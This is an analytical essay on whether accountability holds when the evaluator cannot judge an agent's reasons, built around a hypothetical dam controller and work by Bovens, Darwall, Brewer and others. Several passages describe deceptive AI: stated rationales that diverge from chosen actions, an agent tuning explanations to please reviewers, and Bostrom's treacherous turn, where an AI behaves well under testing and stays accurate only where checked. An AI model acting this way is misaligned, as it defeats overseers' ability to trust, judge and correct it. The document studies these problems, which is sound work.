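# Accountability When the Evaluator Cannot Judge the Agent's Reasons

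## What calling an agent to account involves

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain and justify its conduct to the other, who can ask questions, pass judgement and attach consequences. Ministers stand in this relation to parliaments, surgeons to disciplinary tribunals, and public agencies to auditors. The word comes from bookkeeping, and Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to the England of William I, who in 1085 made landholders render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents then assessed and listed in the Domesday Books. Now citizens call the authorities to account. Those who ask for an account today often know far less about the matter than those who give it, a difficulty the king's agents hardly had because they could go and look at the land.

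A lay jury may have to weigh an engineer's testimony, or a parliament may have to review a central bank's interest-rate decisions, without the expertise to judge the reasoning. People who rely on AI systems may face the same difficulty when a system's reasoning is beyond their understanding. On one view, accountability fails when the person demanding reasons cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. On other views, it survives because the agent still owes an answer, or because public standards, competent reviewers or later investigators can be used to judge it.

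In this report, the agent is the party whose conduct is in question, and the evaluator is the party that calls the agent to account and judges it. Political scientists usually call them the "actor" and the "forum". The competence gap is the difference between what the agent can work out and what the evaluator can check.

### A dam and a town council

In a hypothetical case, an automated controller runs a dam above a farming town. One spring night it opens the gates well before the reservoir is full, flooding farmland downstream. The town council asks why, though it has no hydrologist to assess the answer. The controller replies in writing that the snow was melting faster than forecast, rain was on its way, and holding the water would have risked a larger, uncontrolled spill two days later.

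Suppose that 80% of the controller's early releases are made for sound reasons, meaning reasons that a competent hydrologist with the same data would accept as sufficient. The other 20% are not, though their explanations may seem just as good. Whether a release damages crops also depends on the weather, so it can turn out well or badly whether or not the reasons for it were sound.

A controller is an odd party to call to account because nobody can shame or fine it. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) apply Bovens's definition to language models and address this problem by treating the AI system as a "proxy actor". The system's stated rationale serves as the account, but they do not claim that the system is a person or a moral agent. In the dam case, the controller can likewise supply the reasons, while the company that operates it bears the consequences, such as tighter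 conditions on the company's permit. Bovens describes a similar approach to large organisations, where courts often hold the corporation itself to account and so avoid having to work out which official did what.

The controller needs to have reasons only in a minimal sense. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take a suitable definition from earlier work on human control of automated systems, in which a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The controller meets this definition because it would have kept the gates shut if the snow had stayed frozen.

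### From demand to consequence

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has "an obligation to explain and to justify" what it did, the forum may ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. He keeps the definition narrow because in ordinary political talk the word is also used for transparency, fairness, responsiveness and good government in general. If the dam company merely published the controller's logs, that would be transparency, since no particular body would have to examine them. A meeting with farmers before the flood season would be participation, since accountability concerns what the agent has already done. A switch that let the council shut the gates would be control rather than accountability, since no one would be explaining the agent's actions.

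His checklist of seven elements reduces to five steps: demand, answer, questioning, judgement and consequence. They ask very different things of the council.

Demanding an account takes almost no expertise. The council has to know that water covered the fields, and it must have standing, which is the right to ask. Standing doesn't depend on any skill in judging the reply. The agent's obligation to respond may be formal, as when an official must report to a supervisory agency, or informal, as at a press conference.

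The agent has to produce the explanation, and Bovens requires it to be directed at a specific forum, which excludes propaganda and information addressed to the public at large. The council must therefore at least be able to take the explanation in, and sheer volume can prevent that. Baum and colleagues point out that an oversight regime is not open to inspection if it produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read, even if every one is correct.

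Bovens describes questioning as a challenge either to the adequacy of the information or to the legitimacy of the conduct. A lay council will usually be better at challenging legitimacy. Councillors have as much to say as any hydrologist about whether it was acceptable to put the farms at risk for the town's sake, but they will probably not think to ask whether the melt estimate allowed for ground that was already saturated.

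The competence gap matters most at the step of judgement. The council must be able to assess the controller's reasons to accept or reject them on their merits. It could still reach a verdict without assessing them, by checking the release against a rule, looking at the damage, following an adviser or tossing a coin. Bovens's definition allows all of these. It requires that the forum can pass judgement but sets no standard for how well it does so. His examples of forums include courts, professional peers, journalists and voters, and he sets no test of competence for them. Other definitions are stricter. Olsen's (2015), quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes the application of normative standards for assessing "conduct and reasons given", which would exclude a coin toss.

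Imposing consequences requires power, which a body other than the evaluator may hold. Ombudsmen and audit offices often cannot enforce their findings and leave it to parliament to press the minister. A council could likewise send its finding to a dam regulator. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because it distinguishes being held to account from a non-committal exchange of information. The consequences need not actually follow, and they may be no more than bad publicity. But whether the agent deserves them depends on the evaluator's judgement, so a mistake in the judgement carries over to the consequences.

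Bovens also distinguishes whether a relation counts as accountability, which has a yes-or-no answer, from how adequate the arrangement is, which is a matter of degree. For Bovens, the relation between the council and the controller counts as accountability however little the council knows, and the competence gap is a defect in the arrangement. Anyone who thinks the gap destroys accountability altogether has to reject his definition in favour of something closer to Olsen's.

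### Answerability, blame and liability

Moral philosophers use some of the same words for a condition that requires no hearing. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argues that the three terms in its title are distinct conceptions of moral responsibility. Angela Smith's reply of the same name (2012) quotes his definitions and disputes the division. For Shoemaker, to be answerable is to be open to assessment of the reasons one takes to justify one's actions. To be accountable is to be open to sanction for flouting the demands that define a relationship, and an expression of resentment can count as a sanction. In his examples, a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary is answerable, and she is quietly disappointed, while a husband who has had several affairs is accountable, and his wife swings a golf club at him when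 she finds out.

Smith replies that the two stories differ in how serious the failing is, not in the kind of responsibility involved. If the first wife lost patience and shouted that she does not like carnations, nothing about the husband or his conduct would change, so her outburst could not move him from one kind of responsibility to another. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. It means being open "in principle" to demands for justification.

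Whoever is right, being answerable does not yet mean being to blame. According to Baum and colleagues, the agent first owes an answer, which may be a justification or an excuse. A justification denies that the conduct was at fault, while an excuse concedes the fault but shows that blame would be unfair. Blame is considered only if both kinds of answer fail. The dam company might argue that the release was right and the crop was the smaller loss, or it might admit that the release was a mistake and show that a sensor had failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

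*Answering for Crime*, by the legal philosopher Antony Duff (2007), bases its account of criminal law on the distinction between responsibility, understood as answerability, and liability. A defendant who pleads self-defence answers for the blow, but the court does not convict if the plea succeeds. Someone can also be liable to pay for conduct that was fully justified. For example, a law could make the dam company compensate every flooded farmer whatever the reasons for the release. The council could then ensure that the farmers were paid without forming a view of the hydrology, but it would need such a view to decide whether anybody deserved blame.

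### What "assessing reasons" can mean

The complaint that the council cannot assess the controller's reasons is ambiguous, because assessing covers at least five activities of very unequal difficulty.

Following the words of an explanation is easiest. Any councillor can understand that melting snow fills reservoirs and that full reservoirs spill, without having any idea whether the explanation is true. Checking each step is harder, because someone has to obtain the snow data, confirm that the stated melt rate follows from them, and confirm that the inflow would have exceeded what the spillway can carry. A council might manage the arithmetic but not understand the melt model.

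Reasoning can be correct at every step and still lead to a poor decision, because it supports one option and leaves out the others. Perhaps the controller could have let out half the water over four days and kept the fields dry. To judge the choice, the council would have to compare it with the options the controller passed over, including some that no councillor would think of. A clearer explanation of the chosen option does not help much with this, and may make it harder to notice what was left out.

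A further question is whether the stated reason was the real one, which writers on AI call faithfulness. The hydrology might be faultless even if the gates opened because an early release earns more from the turbines. Nguyen and colleagues set this question aside because, they argue, a forum judges the explanation it receives, not the hidden process behind it. In their own experiments, however, the models' stated rationales and chosen actions diverged.

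The evaluator can instead ignore the reasons and judge only the result. Bovens notes that the literature separates accountability for the procedure from accountability for the product. The council can see that the fields are under water, but to judge what difference the release made, it must also estimate the flood that would have come had the gates stayed shut, which again requires hydrology. The visible damage is also weak evidence about the reasons, because sound releases flood fields too.

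### Four claims in one question

People who doubt that accountability survives a competence gap may have any of four claims in mind. Without a competent evaluator:

- (a) the agent owes no answer;
- (b) the demand for an answer makes no sense;
- (c) no verdict on the answer has a justification;
- (d) the practice of demanding answers does no good.

Claim (a) concerns obligation. Baum and colleagues hold that people remain entitled to an answer even when nobody can give a technically adequate one. In their example, an AI secretary kept declining a student's requests for supervision. The student may still demand an answer from the professor who deployed it, even if the professor cannot reconstruct which factors led the system to decline. This argument needs an extension before it bears on (a), because the shortfall in the professor's case lies with the party who answers, while in the council's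 case it lies with the party who asks.

Claim (b) concerns intelligibility. Smith observes that it would make no sense to demand that she justify her height, because her height reflects no judgement of hers about reasons. Her test applies to the thing to be justified, and she adds that a demand can be intelligible even if nobody is in a position to make it legitimately. Gary Watson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises, adds a condition on the person addressed, who must be presumed able to understand the demand. Neither condition concerns the asker's competence. A defender of (b) would have to add one that does, perhaps that asking for reasons is pointless unless the asker can take them up as reasons, and then explain why this makes the demand senseless rather than just unproductive.

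Claim (c) concerns warrant, and a verdict can be correct without it. If the council approves every early release, it will be right 80% of the time, whether or not it reads the explanations. Someone who knows the 80% figure may have good grounds for thinking that a given release was probably sound, but those grounds come from the controller's record, and the answer to the council's question adds nothing to them.

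Claim (d) concerns effects, and much depends on which effects one wants. Bovens lists democratic control, a check on the abuse of power, and learning, along with two indirect benefits, legitimacy and the catharsis that a public inquiry can bring after a disaster. Farmers who have lost a crop may gain something from a hearing where they can voice their grievance, however well the council judges the melt model. Learning depends more on the evaluator's judgment, since an evaluator who approves bad reasons may teach the agent to keep offering them. Bovens also mentions that school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports online, and that head teachers increasingly feel obliged to account for themselves in public, although there is little evidence that many parents act on the detailed findings. This evidence is weak because it comes from a footnote, the parents may have been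 uninterested rather than unable to judge, and a head teacher who feels obliged does not necessarily run a better school. Still, it suggests that an audience can affect an agent without doing much judging.

The four claims are largely independent. A passer-by can ask the dam company an intelligible question that it has no duty to answer, so (a) can be true when (b) is false. A hearing can console the farmers but end in a worthless verdict, so (c) can be true when (d) is false. An answer can be owed even when giving it helps nobody, so (d) does not establish (a). Only (b) comes close to implying another claim, because if the demand made no sense, it would be hard to say what the agent owed in reply.

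## The view that accountability fails when the evaluator cannot judge the answer

People who think that accountability fails under a competence gap usually start from claim (c), that no verdict on the answer has a justification, and draw a conclusion about the whole relation. Their argument runs:

1. Holding an agent to account includes judging the answer it gives.
2. An evaluator judges an answer only if the verdict depends on how good the agent's reasons are.
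3. If an evaluator cannot tell good reasons from bad ones, the verdict does not depend on how good they are.
4. So an evaluator who cannot tell good reasons from bad ones does not hold the agent to account.

A hearing before an evaluator who cannot judge the answer may still have questions, replies and penalties. But the council would be just as likely to penalize the controller after a sound explanation as after an unsound one.

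Premise 1 relies on a definition of accountability like Olsen's, not Bovens's. Its defenders can say that a town holds a hearing so that its verdict will depend on reasons, since it could otherwise just draw lots.

Premise 3 is close to a truism, but people often apply it by inferring from the council's ignorance of hydrology that it cannot tell good explanations from bad. That inference is less obvious, since someone who knows nothing about engines may still pick the better of two mechanics by noticing that one keeps contradicting himself. The argument therefore also has to show that such indirect signs are inadequate, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone has shown this.

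### Three councils

Discriminating power is how much more often an evaluator rejects unsound reasons than sound ones. Suppose three councils each hear the controller's reasons for 100 early releases, 80 of them sound and 20 unsound. All three councils accept 90% of the sound reasons, but they differ in how many unsound ones they accept. Every rejection brings a penalty.

| Unsound answers accepted | Chance that an accepted release was sound | Chance that a rejected release was unsound | Extra risk of penalty for unsound reasons |
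|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 of 90, or 80% | 2 of 10, or 20% | 0 points |
| 60% | 72 of 84, or 86% | 8 of 16, or 50% | 30 points |
| 10% | 72 of 74, or 97% | 18 of 26, or 69% | 80 points |

If a share *s* of the releases is sound, and the council accepts a share *a* of the sound answers and a share *b* of the unsound ones, the chance that an accepted release was sound is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). When *a* equals *b*, this chance is *s*, which anyone could have given before the hearing. The extra risk of penalty for an unsound release is *a* − *b*.

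The first council fits the argument exactly. The town learns nothing from its approval, and eight of the ten releases it penalises were sound. The controller runs a 10% risk of penalty whether its reasons are good or bad. Doubling the penalty would not help, because the expected penalty would double in both cases.

The second council reaches the right verdict in 80 cases out of 100, no better than a council that approves everything unread. But an unsound release is four times as likely to draw a penalty as a sound one. An evaluator can therefore give the agent a reason to act well without increasing the number of correct verdicts. The third council gets 90 cases right, but nearly a third of the releases it rejects are sound, because sound releases are much more common.

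These figures are for explanations of fixed quality. An agent that learns what a council likes may improve its explanations instead of its releases. Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, in which stated reasons diverged from chosen actions, give some grounds for this worry.

### Juries and the experts they need

The best-known statement of the problem in American law is from a 1901 article on expert witnesses by Learned Hand, later a federal judge. Cheng, Currier and Hampton, in *Embracing Deference*, quote his question of how a jury can judge between two statements that each rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Hand wrote that a court calls the expert "just because they [the jurors] are incompetent for such a task", so the ignorance that makes the expert necessary also stops the jury from choosing between experts. Saks (2023) sees the same problem for the judge,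 who must screen out unsound testimony before the jury hears it and is usually a layperson too. Saks calls relying on a witness's credibility instead "more of an illusion than a solution".

Hand considered it an anomaly for experts to testify as witnesses before a lay jury. He described two older methods, in which the court either picked jurors with experience of the matter or took advice directly from skilled persons. He thought a better way of arranging trials was available, and did not conclude that courts should stop hearing technical cases. Ten years later, in a decision quoted by Dillon (2018) in *Expertise on Trial*, he was still complaining that courts "blunder along" without neutral scientific help.

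Another difference is that a jury hears two opposed experts, who have every motive to point out each other's omissions, while the town council hears only one party explaining its own conduct. The council may not learn that a hydrologist would dispute the melt estimate. Hand's worry also applies to the council, but there the difficulty is noticing a bad answer when no one has offered another.

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer gives the fullest defence of the sceptical view in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the dispute, a dozen people who know no mathematics hear from each side and vote. Hardly anyone would trust the result, and Brewer thinks that trials with scientific experts come "disturbingly close" to this procedure.

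Dillon illustrates the juror's task in such a trial with an example adapted from a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1997. A chain-smoking electrician with a family history of lung cancer blames his own cancer on PCBs, chemicals used in electrical transformers. Most scientists doubt that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans, but two tenured medical professors support him, citing mouse studies and a new analysis of human population data. The juror must decide whether those studies support the conclusion, and may also have to choose between these professors and two others who are equally distinguished, have read the same papers and disagree.

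Brewer considers four ways for a layperson to choose, which Dillon sets out in detail. The juror could second-guess the expert, but a juror able to do that would not need the expert. The juror could look for breaches of ordinary rationality, such as self-contradiction, but this would reveal "only a relatively small percentage" of an expert's errors and would miss a mistake in handling complex statistics. A confident manner does not help either, because it is no evidence that what the witness says is true.

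Credentials look more promising, but Brewer has two objections to relying on them. The first is that a juror must rely on some group of recognised experts to know which credentials matter, and must then identify that group by a further credential, and so on without end. Dillon thinks this regress is tolerable in practice because university posts and respected journals are good enough places to stop. The second and more serious objection is that opposing experts often have similar credentials. A juror who faces "competing, sincere, and roughly equally well-credentialed experts" will do no better on average than a coin toss.

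Brewer holds that the rule of law requires decision-makers to have a non-arbitrary route to the facts they find, a norm he calls intellectual due process. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green, it would be right about half the time, but the loser would still have a grievance because nothing connected the finding to the light. Brewer argues that lay courts often violate this norm when they rely on scientific testimony. The later article *No Need to Toss a Coin* starts from the same norm and examines recent proposals for resolving conflicts between experts.

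The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Dillon, they argue that specialists share tacit knowledge that people acquire only by spending time among them, so an outsider cannot become competent just by reading the literature. An outsider who has to choose between specialists falls back on social cues, such as whether someone behaves like a scientist or has money at stake. Collins and Evans call such judgements "very unreliable".

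A very unreliable evaluator can still be of some use. Brewer's coin toss applies only when the experts are sincere and their credentials match. His remark about rationality is also a concession, because a lay evaluator who catches a small percentage of bad reasoning has a little discriminating power. If the council accepted 90% of sound answers and 85% of unsound ones, because a few unsound answers contradicted themselves, approval would raise the chance that an answer was sound only from 80% to 81%. That is slightly better than a coin toss, though few people would call it a competent review.

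The two ideas also differ in that discriminating power depends on whether an evaluator's verdicts follow the quality of the reasons, while Brewer asks whether the evaluator has grounds for trusting the method. A council that happened to have a good instinct for spotting evasive prose could have discriminating power without having such grounds. The controller would then have a real incentive to reason well, even though no councillor could defend the council's verdicts. Brewer's argument therefore supports claim (c) most strongly. It gives much less support to claim (d), because how manner and credentials relate to truth is partly a matter for studies of actual judges and juries.

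### An audience that is able and willing

In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make a parallel argument about the computer models that governments and firms use to make decisions. They argue that publishing data and code, as many guidelines ask organisations to do, achieves little unless somebody engages with the published material. They conclude that "without a critical audience, algorithms cannot be held accountable".

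One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers opened the whole model to the public but found that very few people looked at the documentation. They also had the impression that people contested the results less once the model was open, as though openness were a sign of quality. In terms of the three councils, publication had moved the audience towards accepting everything. The evidence is thin because it consists of the developers' impressions, and nobody measured whether the model became better or worse. The audience was also uninterested, which is different from being unable to judge.

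In another example, the US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British model that simulates pensions. The office uses a model of the same type, so its reviewers were well placed to understand Pensim2. But Kemper and Kolkman think it unlikely that an organisation committed to one kind of modelling would question it. A developer who worked on Pensim2 told an interviewer that he had "no idea" how some of its parameters had originally been worked out.

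The Pensim2 case is a problem for the claim in the paper's title, *No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience*. If the audience has to understand the whole model, even the developers do not qualify, and nobody can hold Pensim2 to account. The body of the paper makes the milder claim that the value of transparency depends on finding and keeping critical, informed audiences, and that even these will meet limits, because models run faster than anyone can check them and change before a review is finished. This milder claim allows for better and worse audiences but sets no minimum standard.

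### Reasons out of the evaluator's sight

An argument from the philosophy of religion makes the council's position even worse. In 1979 William Rowe argued that some suffering is evidence against God. His example is a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. No one can think of a greater good that required its pain, so there probably was none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed suffering that served no greater good.

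Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, argued against inferring that suffering has no justification from the fact that we see none. He proposed the condition of reasonable epistemic access, or CORNEA. Under this principle, someone who sees no justification may say that there appears to be none only if it is reasonable to think they would probably have seen one if it existed. *Evidential Arguments from Evil* treats this "seeability" as the crucial issue. A doctor who looks at a needle and sees no virus has learned nothing about whether the needle is clean, because a virus would be invisible. Sceptical theists, who apply the principle to God, say that humans are in the doctor's position with respect to God's reasons.

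The council may be poorly placed to judge the controller's reasons. Suppose that councillors, judging for themselves, recognise a justification in only 5% of the cases where one exists, and never imagine one where there is none. They see no justification for the release on the night of the flood. If the chance that the release was sound was 80% beforehand, it is now 79%. Their failure to see a good reason is almost worthless as evidence, so they cannot condemn the controller on that basis.

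The same problem arises in reverse when an evaluator tries to acquit an agent. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) finds this problem in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's critics had suggested testing an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom replied by describing a scenario he calls the treacherous turn. Good behaviour would not show that the AI had good aims, because a sufficiently intelligent AI with hostile aims would also behave well during the tests and wait until people could no longer stop it.

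Danaher points out that Wykstra's and Bostrom's arguments both block an inference from appearance to reality, and that both rely on the gap between a limited observer and a far abler mind. Wykstra's argument rules out condemning an act because it looks bad, while Bostrom's rules out trusting conduct because it looks good. An evaluator who accepts both can neither condemn nor acquit, so the council would have to decide by assigning the burden of proof. Every answer would fail if the controller had to satisfy the council and pass if the farmers had to prove fault, so neither rule would separate good answers from bad.

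Danaher, who sympathises with people worried about AI, thinks they should notice this serious drawback. Critics have long said that sceptical theism has "devastating effects" on ordinary beliefs and practices, because any horror might serve some good beyond human understanding. Danaher argues that Bostrom's move could have similar effects, which might count as a refutation of the position or as one more reason to fear building such a system. For accountability, this means that no flood, however destructive, counts against an abler agent if that agent may always have a justification that nobody else can see.

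One way out is to reject Wykstra's principle. Justin McBrayer argues in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) that it demands too much, because it requires evidence that would have been different if the conclusion were false, and much good inductive evidence doesn't meet that requirement. An engineer who has watched a gate motor start ten thousand times has good evidence that it started tonight, although the record of past starts would be the same if it had failed. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, defend the principle against McBrayer's main counterexample and distinguish it from a deeper one that they call CORE. If McBrayer is right, the council could rely on the controller's long record, but the answer it had asked for would still add no evidence.

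Other critics, as Wykstra and Perrine note, accept the principle and argue that Rowe's case satisfies it. This reply is more useful to the council because, while nobody explains the deer's death in Rowe's case, the controller puts its reasons in writing, and some of them concern things a layperson can see. If the controller says that rain was on its way when the weather service had forecast none, any councillor can find that out. Councillors still cannot judge the melt model, however. Wykstra's principle therefore blocks some of the council's inferences but not others, depending on which part of the answer they concern.

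Bostrom's half of the argument is harder to limit, because an agent that wanted to deceive could deliberately be accurate wherever the evaluator could check. How much this matters depends on whether the agent has such a motive and can anticipate the checks. A dam controller that only tracks snow and water levels has neither the motive nor the foresight. If a system had both, the council's few successful checks would be weak evidence that the rest of the answer was accurate.

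### How much competence is enough

The four-step argument treats the ability to judge as something an evaluator either has or lacks, but the three councils have it to different degrees. A defender of the view must therefore say how much ability accountability requires. If any amount is enough, a council that catches an occasional contradiction qualifies, and almost no evaluator falls short. If the evaluator must be able to check everything, the developers of Pensim2 fall short along with the town council. A defender who sets the threshold somewhere in between must justify that choice.

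One possible reason is that penalties fail to deter. Suppose an unsound release earns the dam company an extra $100,000 from its turbines. A penalty outweighs that gain only if the extra risk of penalty, multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds $100,000. The council with 80 points of discriminating power needs a penalty above $125,000, and the one with 30 points needs one above about $333,000. A council with 5 points would need a penalty above $2 million, and for a council with zero points no penalty would be large enough.

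The arithmetic gives only one sharp boundary, at zero discriminating power. Above zero there is a rising cost, part of which falls on companies that act well. All these councils also reject one sound answer in ten, so with a $2 million penalty each sound release carries an expected loss of $200,000. A company in that position might keep the gates shut when it should open them. A weak evaluator with heavy penalties can therefore do more harm than one with no penalties, which gives the sceptic a practical point even where discriminating power is above zero. But the level of competence at which the harm outweighs the good depends on the size of the gain, the damage from a flood and the harm from excessive caution, so it will differ between dams, juries and pension models.

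The sceptic can answer that a concept may have clear cases without a sharp boundary. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs make a man not bald. Similarly, accountability would clearly fail when an evaluator has almost no discriminating power. This reply is fair, but it changes what the view claims. The council's ignorance of hydrology is no longer enough to show that accountability has failed, because someone must also find out how close the council's discriminating power is to zero.

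Dillon objects to the standard itself. He argues that writers on expert testimony have made "an impossible demand" by requiring each judge or juror to have expertise in every science that comes before the court. Brewer's own remedy is a decision-maker who wears "two hats", with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon says that as long as the knower has to be a single human being, the only options are judges who know everything or a separate court for each branch of science, and he thinks neither is feasible.

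His solution is to treat the court as the knower. People already say that a bank knew its staff were opening fraudulent accounts, without meaning that any one person held all the facts. Dillon would create an office of scientists within the federal judiciary, covering the fields that come up most often. Before trial, these "scientific adjuncts" would have legal authority to decide questions that need scientific expertise, and once the trial began they would testify as witnesses. Cheng's consensus rule also changes what lay people have to decide. As Evans describes it, courts would ask what the relevant experts believe instead of whether X causes Y.

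Dillon's proposal does not answer most of the sceptical argument. He agrees with Brewer that only someone with expertise in a field can reach a warranted judgement about it, but disagrees about who or what must have that expertise. Brewer is stating a condition for a justified verdict, and such a condition can be correct even if nobody can meet it. That jurors cannot master toxicology would be a good reply if he were claiming they had a duty to. The adjuncts would help with decisions before trial, where they have authority of their own. At trial they would be witnesses, and the jury would again have to assess testimony it could not check, though from a neutral source.

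Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) lower the standard by dividing the work. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, they write that accountability requires "understanding appropriate to the assigned responsibility", together with access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. A materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own role, although neither could do the other's job. Under this proposal, the council in the dam case would be responsible for judging whether the town's safety justified the risk to the farms. It would need to understand the priorities and the trade-off, but could leave the melt model to others.

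The proposal is a design principle that its authors illustrate with two hypothetical cases but have not tested. It mainly concerns what people need to understand when they work with AI or answer for its effects. Extending it to the party who demands the answer raises two problems. First, the council's view of the trade-off depends on how likely the larger spill was, and the council has only the controller's word for that. A controller that overstated the danger could win approval for flooding almost any field. Second, matching responsibility to understanding can make any evaluator adequate by removing whatever it cannot judge. Unless another body takes on the hydrology, the controller answers to nobody for that part of its reasoning.

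Zhu and colleagues guard against one abuse of this idea by writing that a lack of understanding need not remove responsibility from an organisation that is obliged to develop or obtain the knowledge. If the town has given its council the job of reviewing the dam, the council cannot excuse itself by saying that none of its members is a hydrologist, because it has to find one.

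## The view that an answer is owed whether or not the asker can judge it

Brewer objects that lay courts' verdicts have no justification, which leaves open whether anyone had to answer to those courts. When a dam company's release floods a farmer's field, she asks for reasons before anyone reaches a verdict, and she may never reach one herself. On the view discussed here, the company owes her an answer because it flooded her field, even though she doesn't know hydrology. People who hold this view reject claim (a), that the agent owes no answer without a competent evaluator.

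### Where the right to ask comes from

The philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, starts with the example of a man standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, which might take only a grimace, so that he wants the pain to stop. That reason would apply to anyone able to relieve you. Or you could demand that he move, because it is your foot. He can accept this as a reason only if he also accepts your authority to make the demand, and then he must admit that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal, because they depend on one person's authority to address a claim to another. Whoever receives such a claim is "answerable to the addresser", at least for considering the claim if not for complying with it.

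Darwall also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet but denies that anyone may require this of him. Darwall thinks this man fails to respect others as persons, because he recognises no one's authority to demand anything of him. Similarly, a dam company might carefully consider the effect on farms before every release of water but refuse to discuss its decisions with the farmers. The farmers would then have a complaint even if every release was sound.

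The farmer's position differs from that of a neighbour whose land stayed dry. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, distinguishes acts that are simply wrong from acts that wrong a particular person. Breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to, and only that person can release the promiser beforehand or forgive the breach afterwards. Darwall calls this individual authority. Everyone, including bystanders, shares a representative authority to hold people to their moral obligations. So if the release wronged the farmer, the neighbour may also object to it, but he can't forgive it on her behalf.

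None of these powers depends on knowing what the agent knows. A patient whose hand is numb after an operation can ask the surgeon why he cut where he did, because it is her hand and he had agreed to take care of it. If standing came from expertise, a visiting hydrologist with no land in the valley would have a better right to an answer than the farmer, who could gain an equal right by taking a course in hydrology. But the farmer's right comes from what happened to her field, and the course would only change what she could do with the answer.

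People can also confer standing by agreement. In 3:AM's interview *From the Second Person*, Darwall remarks that the interviewer could not have sent him a long list of questions out of the blue. By accepting the invitation, Darwall gave the interviewer standing to send them and to expect answers. Similarly, when a company accepts a permit that requires it to report to the town council, the council's standing rests on the permit as well as on the flood.

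### What competence the asker needs

The competence Darwall requires is not technical. According to *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a review of his 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, anyone who makes a demand presupposes that the other party can comply with it on the grounds that it is legitimate. The other party must be able to see it as something they could justifiably demand of themselves. The asker needs the same general capacity to make and acknowledge demands, which the farmer exercises whenever she lends a neighbour a tractor and expects it back.

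The requirement is therefore a bigger problem for the controller than for the farmer. The controller responds to snow and water levels, but nothing in the case suggests that it can recognise a farmer's authority to ask. On Darwall's conditions, the farmer has to address her demand to a person at the company, even if the controller drafts the reply.

Asking for reasons is also different from giving orders. Darwall argues against the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that expertise is the wrong basis for authority over others. A financial expert may know how you should save for retirement, but that gives her no right to command you. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, accepts the example but argues that expertise can still be one of the grounds of authority. On her reading of Raz, an authority must know what people have reason to do, or defer to somebody who knows. A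 flight attendant who panics in an emergency and shouts random instructions would therefore lack legitimate authority, even if the instructions happened to get everyone off the plane. But Peter agrees with Darwall that political authority does not always need expertise, so a council could have the right to order the gates shut without knowing any hydrology. The farmer who asks why the gates opened is not directing anyone, so her standing entitles her to demand an answer and ask further questions, but not to pass a verdict or impose a penalty.

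The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts whether the account has a secure foundation. He asks how it can be rational to defer to another person's sense of the reasons instead of to the reasons themselves. The question is harder to answer when the other person knows less. Part of the reply is that the company can explain its melt estimate to the farmer without changing it to suit her. But Darwall defines authority, claims, accountability and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, and holds that no premise from outside this circle can establish a conclusion within it. He therefore has no independent proof to offer a company that rejects all four concepts. Darwall's argument has more force against a company that makes demands, such as asking customers to pay their overdue bills, because he thinks that anyone who makes demands already presupposes a shared authority to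 make them.

### Why belief is different

The philosopher Fabienne Peter (2012), in *The procedural epistemic value of deliberation*, extends mutual accountability from conduct to belief, but only between epistemic peers, people who take each other to be equally likely to make a mistake. Suppose two hydrologists with the same data disagree about whether the reservoir would have overflowed. Each has some reason to become less confident, including the one who is right. This reason comes from the colleague's disagreement, not from the evidence about the reservoir, so Peter concludes that peers are accountable to each other as well as to the truth. They should treat each other as equals, spell out their evidence and respond properly to what the other says, a condition she calls uptake.

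An example shows why competence matters here. Suppose each hydrologist gets 95% of such yes-or-no questions right, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If two hydrologists disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If a hydrologist disagrees with a councillor who is right 55% of the time, the hydrologist's chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.45 / (0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55), or about 94%, which is one percentage point lower than before the councillor disagreed.

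The farmer's demand does not weaken in this way, because she is claiming that the company must justify what it did to her, not offering her opinion as evidence about the melt. Her claim is as strong at 55% accuracy as at 95%. Darwall and Peter can therefore both be right, because competence affects how far one person's view should change another's belief but doesn't decide who may ask for a justification.

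The two kinds of accountability overlap. Darwall holds that people have no general standing to demand that others reason logically, but that they gain it in some contexts, such as when they are trying to work out together what to believe. One could extend this to the surgeon, whose careless inference may leave a patient unable to use her hand. She would then have standing to demand careful reasoning from him, even if she couldn't recognise it. Peter's definition of a peer also includes lay people when an issue is too complex for anyone to be an expert, or when each party holds part of the information. Nobody in the valley is an expert on how much risk to the farms the town's safety justifies, so the farmers and the company may well be peers on that question.

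### The person who answers for an AI agent

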